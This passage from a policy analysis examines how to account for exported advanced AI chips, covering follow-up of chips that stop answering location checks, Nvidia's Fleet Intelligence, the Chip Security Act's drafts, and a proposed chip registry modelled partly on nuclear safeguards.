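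The remedy is to follow up each silent chip by its identity. Suppose that, of the 1,990 chips that are silent for ordinary reasons, 1,500 respond again within a month and the other 490 are in long-term storage or broken. Suppose also that owners can produce 95% of those 490 when asked.

| Which chips are on the list | Honest | Diverted | Share diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent this month | 1,990 | 500 | 20% |
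| Silent for three months in a row | about 490 | 500 | 51% |
| Silent for three months, and the owner can't produce them | about 25 | 500 | 95% |

An inspector sampling from the whole fleet would have to check about 600 chips for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 500 missing chips. The inspector would need to check only five for the same chance if the sample came from chips that have been silent for three months.

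This only works if someone has to resolve the case of each silent chip by a deadline. A case is resolved when the chip replies again, the owner returns the broken part, an inspector sees the chip in its box, or the owner reports it missing. Without that requirement, the 500 diverted chips can stay on the list indefinitely alongside the broken ones.

Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, points out that delay-based checks reveal little about chips that are being shipped or stored. Nvidia explained the gap in Megaspeed's stock by saying that the chips were in additional warehouses. Location checks would have listed all of those chips as silent, which would neither support nor refute the explanation. But inspectors would have known from the list which chips to look for in those warehouses.

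A network search can find chips that never reply to a landmark server. In October 2026, 32 restricted chips were visible on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned carrier. Four ordinary AI servers hold that many, while Epoch AI's median estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled into China in two years. The finding doesn't show when or how the chips arrived. A careful operator would also keep such machines from being visible, so a search of Chinese networks that finds few chips is not evidence that there are few.

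### Demonstrations and costs

Engineers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips, using landmark servers hosted on Google's cloud, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The demonstration shows that chips already on sale can do this without new hardware, but not how well the method would work against an owner trying to defeat it.

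IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is hard to reconcile with another IAPS estimate, which Transformer reports, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Renting existing cloud servers, as the demonstration did, might explain some of the gap. The servers are cheap by either estimate, since even $12.5 million is 2.5% of the value of the Super Micro servers that prosecutors tie directly to China.

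None of these figures seems to include the cost of following up on silent chips. In the invented fleet, which has only 100,000 chips, spending $50 of staff time on each of about 2,000 silences a month would cost $1.2 million a year, which may well be more than the signals cost.

The most thorough comparison of methods is a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about the report, lists their four tests: a method must be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They assessed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four tests.

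The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks. This is a strong result about cost, but every run shares the same model's assumptions, including how often a chip that doesn't respond leads to an investigation. CSET also found serious limitations in ping-based checks and recommends keeping physical inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. Avellar would likewise use delay-based checks first and send inspectors when something looks wrong.

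### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool that does part of this, Fleet Intelligence, which it introduced in 2025 to help customers monitor their chips. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool for companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds"). Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported at least 136,000. Martin also reports that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites.

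The owner installs a program on each server, and the program sends readings to an Nvidia cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool judges location from these readings and communication delays. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool offers cryptographic proof of identity only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not for the H100's generation. Nvidia has not said when the requirement starts or exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

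The tool improves on a seller's records that end at delivery, but its results go to the seller. Nvidia will learn which chips have stopped reporting, and it has the same mixed incentives about acting on that as it has about site visits. A front company may also not install the program, or may remove it after a few months. Nvidia's response to customers whose chips stop reporting will matter more than how precisely the tool locates the rest.

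### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some kind of check on AI chips sent abroad. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The text below comes from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a June proposal by the act's House sponsor to add it to the annual defence bill.

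Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could accept:

- periodic inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site;
- periodic formal statements that every chip is accounted for, from American-headquartered companies, their subsidiaries or others the department considers reliable;
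- ping-based location checks;
- other methods that give significant confidence that a chip has not gone to a prohibited country.

The formal statements are the weakest of these, because the holder vouches for its own stock. The text partly compensates by requiring American companies to certify that they keep continuous, secure control of the chips, including repairs and disposal. That may suit a large American cloud company running its own data centres. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner might have time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

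The rules on silent chips have changed the most. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) reproduces the original bill, and Rehman quotes the committee's version.

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports to BIS | Exporters must report credible information about diversion or tampering | The rule must require a report when a check fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted | The rule may require such a report |
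| Government record of locations and end users | Optional | Optional | Optional |

Under the original wording, an exporter could have argued that a silent chip was not "credible information". The committee's version closed this gap by covering chips whose location the check failed to confirm, including silent ones, and it still allowed a reasonable time for repairs. The June text replaces "must" with "may", leaving the decision to the Commerce Department, which greatly weakens a system in which silence is the main sign of diversion.

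The department could also record each chip's location and current end user, and require companies to supply the information. These records could become the basis of a chip registry, but the department does not have to create one.

The June text excludes chips inside the United States. A smuggler like Alan Hao Hsu, who bought chips there, would have no reason to comply with a condition on exports. The requirement also appears to apply when chips are exported or transferred, so it might not cover chips already abroad unless their owners move them again.

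People would have to follow up when chips go silent. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), projected that the committee's version would require 10 more staff at BIS and $12 million up to 2031. If the law covered 5 million chips abroad and 2% were silent each month, those 10 people would have to handle 100,000 cases a month, or about one per minute each, while also writing the regulations and processing licences. Sellers and owners would therefore have to resolve nearly all of the cases and refer only the unresolved ones to BIS.

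By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the final defence bill. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on 3 December. People familiar with the negotiations said the bill had changed little, but negotiators had not yet released the final text, so it was unclear whether reporting would be compulsory.

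The Act was not yet law. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but this one has been unusually contentious. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that the House approved its version in July by only 216 votes to 212, a week after Democrats blocked the Senate's version over the war in Iran. Support for the bill was still tenuous in early December, according to a headline on the website of Defense Daily, which published *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*.

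### Feasibility and security

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This objection has since become less convincing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had told him "yeah, of course we can do this". He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement.

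The June text allows a year and doesn't require any location check that involves changing the hardware. This addresses a reasonable objection to the original 180-day deadline, which was that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. IAPS thinks six months could be enough for the software approach.

Security specialists worry that the location checks would give attackers a new way in. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, identifies two targets. One is the protected part of the chip that holds the identity key, which the system would connect to a network. The other is the landmark servers. CSET estimates that the world would need between 39 and 500 of them. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, warns that weakened chips could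 also endanger allied countries.

These concerns are reasonable, and any new firmware can contain mistakes. But R Street goes too far in arguing that a network path would defeat the whole purpose of the protected area, since that area is partly meant for proving a chip's identity remotely. An attack on the landmark servers would more likely make many chips miss their location checks without having been moved than expose customers' data. A smuggler could still take advantage of the confusion to ship chips.

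The June text of the Chip Security Act says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, or anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. This protects companies from having to install a kill switch under this law, but it doesn't ban kill switches. Supporters sometimes overstate this protection. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, for example, claims that the Act explicitly forbids backdoors and kill switches.

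### Offline sites and customer trust

Some legitimate data centres keep their chips on isolated networks, often because they do sensitive work, so a ping-based check can't reach them. The Act accepts inspections instead, which is sensible as long as owners can't isolate their chips merely to avoid being checked. A buyer who declares a site offline should expect visits at short notice, with the inspector choosing which chips to test.

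Chip companies also fear that foreign customers will distrust American hardware that reports its location and buy from Huawei or another competitor instead. Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the industry group ITI objected in particular to the bill's mention of "workload verification methods", which might reveal what customers were computing. The bill's June text no longer mentions these methods. A ping reveals only a rough distance, considerably less than the data collected by Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia itself chose to impose.

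Some customers may welcome the checks. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an Nvidia partner with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval to buy chips. The June text encourages this bargain by calling for the Commerce Department to recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Customers' willingness to accept tracking may depend mostly on whether they get their chips faster in return.

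Infobae (2026) reports that Foster plans to go further next year with a bill requiring each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. If that made a chip useless without a valid licence, a smuggler could no longer profit from a chip while keeping it silent, and there would be much less need to track down silent chips. But the Chip Security Act's supporters have promised customers that they don't want a kill switch, and this requirement would come very close to one.

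## Could a registry account for every advanced AI chip?

Sales reports, data centre counts and location checks each cover one part of a chip's life, and different companies keep the records. A chip registry would combine them, with one entry per chip listing its identity, holder and location.

### How a registry would work

The published proposals, combined with practices that already work for nuclear material and missiles, suggest five steps:

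1. **Manufacture.** The packager registers each working chip. Its total has to agree with the number of good dies that the foundry reports sending.
2. **Transfer.** The seller lists the chips it is sending and the buyer confirms which ones arrived. Until the buyer signs, the seller remains responsible for them.
3. **Count.** Each holder reports, perhaps every quarter, which chips it has and where they are.
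4. **Audit.** Someone independent of the holder picks chips at random from the registry and asks to see them at short notice.
5. **Removal.** A chip comes off the list only when someone independent has confirmed that it was destroyed.

Suppose a Malaysian company has 1,000 chips registered in its name, secretly resells 400 to a buyer in China and continues to report all 1,000. The quarterly count won't expose this because the company does the counting. But if an auditor picks ten of the 1,000 at random and asks to check each one's identity cryptographically, there is a 99% chance that at least one will be missing.

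The main proposals would use a registry for different purposes. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed one in 2023 to catch chips smuggled past American export controls. Shavit wanted a complete list from which inspectors could sample chips when looking for forbidden training runs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describe an international registry that would show governments how much computing power each company or country has, though they don't all agree that it would be a good idea. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, have in mind an agreement between rivals such as the United States and China, either of which might spend billions of dollars to evade it. They would therefore consider adding security cameras and moving chips into a few monitored data centres,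 though companies would still own the chips.

A registry for export controls could leave out chips that China makes for itself, but one for a treaty on AI training could not.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) mentions a proposal to keep the registry on a blockchain, a shared ledger whose entries are very hard to alter. This would prevent someone from quietly rewriting an old entry, but not from entering false information in the first place, such as the name of a front company.

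### Why a world total is not enough

Subtracting the chips that are accounted for from all the chips ever made would be an unreliable way to count missing chips, although much easier than keeping a registry. Smuggled chips are a small part of a very large and uncertain total.

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled, about 3% of a world stock of roughly 22 million at the end of 2025. A 1% error in the stock figure would be 220,000 H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of Epoch AI's low estimate of the total smuggled. The table uses the plutonium rule, in which the detectable loss is 3.29 times the standard deviation.

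| Uncertainty of the world total | Standard deviation, in H100-equivalents | Loss detected 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 88,000 | 290,000 |
| 1% | 220,000 | 724,000 |
| 2% | 440,000 | 1.4 million |
| 5% | 1.1 million | 3.6 million |

A worldwide balance with an uncertainty of 2% would probably miss a loss the size of Epoch AI's median estimate. It would be likely to detect a loss only near the top of Epoch AI's range, 1.6 million.

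Public estimates are much less certain than that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that chip companies don't consistently disclose their sales. Most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two, which implies a standard deviation of around 20% for a single estimate. Errors partly cancel when the estimates are added, but the relative error would have to shrink twentyfold to reach 1%. The data also cover only five chip designers and do not subtract retired chips, so a scrapped chip can't be told apart from a smuggled one.

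The world total is sensitive to bookkeeping errors. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected its estimate because it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from a category for other owners. The error had inflated the total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, which was 1.5 times the median estimate of all smuggling.

Differences in timing can also make records disagree. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the American company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, Google's AI chips, in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, if two companies recorded the same transfers a month apart, their totals would differ by around 650,000 H100-equivalents.

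The makers' confidential records would give a far better production figure. But a material balance also needs a worldwide physical count to compare with that figure, and even a perfect balance would not show who had lost the chips.

National trade figures give a slightly better idea of where to look. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Epoch AI calls this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction, since the exporter has much more reason to hide the sale than the Chinese importer does. But honest trade through a third country such as Singapore could also cause the gap, as it does in trade figures for chemicals.

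The difference between two of Epoch AI's estimates of China's share of AI computing power doesn't measure smuggling, because one is based on who owns the chips, the other on where they are, and they cover different periods. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI's customs-based estimate is that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China.

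Individual records avoid most of these problems. If a clerk in Texas registers 1,000 chips twice, the duplicate identities reveal the mistake. The double entry can't cancel out a shortage of 1,000 chips in Malaysia, as it could in a world total.

### Chips sold before the registry began

Scher and Thiergart point out that millions of AI chips already exist and that, as far as they know, nobody has tracked them centrally. Someone would have to reconstruct an opening inventory.

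A registry would best start with the chipmakers' records of serial numbers and first buyers. Each buyer would then declare which chips it still has and who received the rest. If the registrar instead began by asking companies what they hold, a company that had bought 1,000 chips and secretly resold 400 could declare 600, and its account would show no shortfall.

Some honest companies won't be able to explain a shortage, perhaps because they sold old servers to a dealer that has since closed. The registrar would need to list chips missing at the start separately, so that they aren't confused with later losses. Their serial numbers are worth keeping, because some may turn up in a repair claim or, like those of the Gigabyte rack, in a lender's papers.

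Fast growth makes this problem less serious with time. The computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock of computing power grows at the same rate, chips sold before the registry began will make up 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three. At that rate, each year of delay also makes the unregistered stock 2.5 times larger, which is a reason not to delay the registry. Chips already in China will still work there even as their share of the world's total shrinks.

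### Getting chips onto the list, and off it

New chips are easier to account for because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. Sastry and colleagues call chips that a factory makes without registering them "ghost chips", by analogy with home-made guns that have no serial number. They think this is unlikely. Baker suggests checking for it by putting sensors on the production machines and monitoring the factory's purchases of materials and everything that leaves the site.

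The two million TSMC dies that reached Huawei point to a more likely gap. TSMC recorded them, but allegedly for the wrong customer. A registry that included only chips declared as AI chips could have missed them all. The registry should therefore initially include any die that could end up in an AI chip, and let the maker remove those that turn out to be something else.

Each chip also needs an identity that is hard to copy. Sastry and colleagues consider it an open question how to add one cheaply without harming the chip. Ansari notes that hardware fingerprints need more research. Scher and Thiergart doubt that the secret key in Nvidia's H100 would withstand an attack by a determined government, though it may well be good enough against a reseller who swaps labels.

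Failed chips are a bigger weakness than ghost chips because owners routinely write them off. If 5% of a million chips fail each year, owners will ask to remove 50,000 from the registry. If only 2% of those requests are false, 1,000 working chips will drop out of the registry, more than enough to reach the November rule's threshold for serving Chinese customers. Baker would have inspectors witness or cameras record the destruction, or require owners to store old chips until they are obsolete. Storage needs no witness, but the chips must be counted for several more years, and a storeroom of chips reported as broken is an obvious target for theft.

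Resale also complicates audits because a holder can always claim that the chip an auditor wants to see was sold the day before. Baker proposes requiring holders to keep each chip for a minimum period before shipping it on. The registry would also have to include sales within the United States, which would probably require an act of Congress because export law doesn't cover them.

Sastry and colleagues suggest exempting small buyers, mostly to protect their privacy. But if the rules exempt anyone with fewer than 100 chips, 20 shell companies can buy 99 each, for a total of 1,980. American tax law addresses a similar trick by requiring a business to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 even if the customer splits it into several related transactions. A registry could treat related buyers as one, provided someone checks who owns them. It would be simpler to record all transfers of data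 centre chips and exempt small holders only from the quarterly count.

### Secrecy and foreign holders

A complete registry would show how much computing power each AI company has and, as deliveries arrive, how fast it is expanding. Competitors and foreign intelligence agencies would want this information. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator collecting reports on companies' use of computing power would be an unusually attractive target for spies, and that staff who later joined a competitor could take the knowledge with them. A registry would carry the same risks.

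The registry doesn't need to include what a chip is computing or which rack it is in. Holders could file each chip's exact location in encrypted form and unlock only the entries that an auditor selects. That would keep most of the details private, although the registrar would still know how many chips each company had bought. Baker observes that governments have accepted more sensitive disclosures. Nearly all countries disclose where their nuclear energy plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of nuclear weapon bases.

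Jurisdiction is a harder problem. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% is in China. The remaining 18% or so is in other countries, including those where diversion usually starts. An American registrar could make registration a condition of sale in these countries and refuse more chips to a company that stopped reporting. But its auditors would need the host government's permission to enter the company's building, and it could do little to a front company that never intended to buy again.

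### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Baker sees several similarities between chips and nuclear material. Both have civilian and dangerous uses, private owners as well as governments hold both, and inspectors have to check accounts of both without learning secrets they don't need. Some of the differences make chips easier to account for than nuclear material, and others make them harder.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
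|---|---|---|
| Exact count | Impossible for powders and liquids | Possible |
| Producers | Plants and mines in many countries | Fewer than 20 factories for the most advanced chips |
| Growth | Slow | Computing power sold grows about 2.5-fold a year |
| Holders | About 700 facilities under IAEA inspection | Many private companies, which can resell |
| Traces of secret activity | Particles that inspectors can collect | Nothing comparable |
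| How long a loss matters | Thousands of years for plutonium | Several years |
| Duty to accept inspectors | A treaty, for most countries | No treaty |

Chips are mostly easier to account for than nuclear material physically, but harder politically. The IAEA can ask to see a reactor because the government agreed to allow inspections, while a data centre owner in Malaysia has made no such agreement.

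Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. This offers limited reassurance, because a lot of plutonium could leave a large reprocessing plant unnoticed. The known failures involved secret plants, which the IAEA mostly learned about from national intelligence agencies. Baker also points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Inspectors started with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear plants. That is a good argument for starting a registry with new, exported chips and extending it later.

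### Declared chips and hidden chips

Recent studies of AI agreements are fairly optimistic about accounting for declared chips. Scher and Thiergart think a registry of owners and locations would be feasible in less than a year, given the political will. Ansari rates a registry as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering but no fundamental research, and considers physical inspections ready to use now, though labour-intensive. Ansari is more pessimistic about technology for proving what chips have been used for. On-chip features that measure computation would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, and by then chip manufacturing may no longer be concentrated in so few places.

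Hidden chips are harder to account for. Baker and colleagues argue that a system is only about as reliable as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. Perfect audits of declared data centres would lead a careful cheat to go elsewhere. They doubt that inspectors could find a well-hidden data centre from satellite images and public information, especially if its owner spreads the chips over many small sites. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that searching for buildings is less dependable than tracking chips from the factory, though it might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

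A registry can show which chips have left their declared location and who had them last, but not where they went. Finding them would still depend on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, and nobody knows how well these would work against a small, loyal group hiding them.

### Staff and costs

Baker estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine in a worldwide system, assuming 2.5 billion chips. To have a 90% chance of catching a violation that uses 100,000 chips for a year, they would have to examine 58,000 chips a year. For a violation that uses 10,000 chips, they would have to examine 580,000. By Baker's rough count, the IAEA examines about 140,000 items a year and checks 25,000 seals. If each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, as Shavit guesses, the work would take 58 to 580 people, compared with the IAEA's 280 inspectors in 2021.

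Interrupting data centres for inspections also costs money. Baker estimates that if examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day, the loss would be 0.006% of world output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. The estimate for chips makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that AI chips produce all of the world's output, so the real cost should be far lower. Baker calls these calculations extremely rough.

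These estimates may also understate the work needed to catch smugglers, because they assume one worldwide sample. Learning which company has lost chips requires a sample from each company. If 1,000 companies each had to show 300 chips a year, enough for a 95% chance of noticing a 1% loss at a large holder, the audits would require 300,000 checks a year and 300 inspectors. BIS could not do this even with the ten extra staff that the Chip Security Act might bring.

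### Who should run it?

| Registrar | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip and server makers | Already have the serial numbers and first buyers | Would be checking their own customers, and each sees only its own products |
| BIS | Can demand records and block further sales | Few staff, and no right to enter foreign buildings |
| Accredited auditors | Could hire enough people and visit many countries | May go easy on a holder that pays them |
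| An international body | Could match records across borders and might seem more neutral | No treaty gives it access, and it would take years to set up |

Baker and colleagues discuss a version of this choice for treaties. Countries may trust a neutral inspector more than a rival's, but a neutral body takes longer to create and has no intelligence agency of its own. As a compromise, they suggest that a national office hire citizens of other countries to do some of the work.

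There are good reasons to divide the jobs among several organisations. Makers should file the serial numbers because nobody else has them. For exported American chips, BIS is the obvious choice to keep the registry, since it already receives some sales reports and can punish false ones. Accredited auditors could do most of the visits, alongside officials from the host country. BIS should choose the auditors and pay them from a fee on each chip, because a holder that picks its own auditor can look for a "friendly" one, as prosecutors say happened in the Super Micro case. A $10 fee on each of 5 million exported chips would raise $50 million, or about $167,000 for each of the 300 inspectors.

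An international body makes more sense for a future treaty that also covers Chinese chips, because China would be unlikely to let BIS audit its data centres. If the American registry used a published format for chip identities and transfers, other governments could keep compatible records, and an international body could later compare the records without reconstructing another opening inventory.
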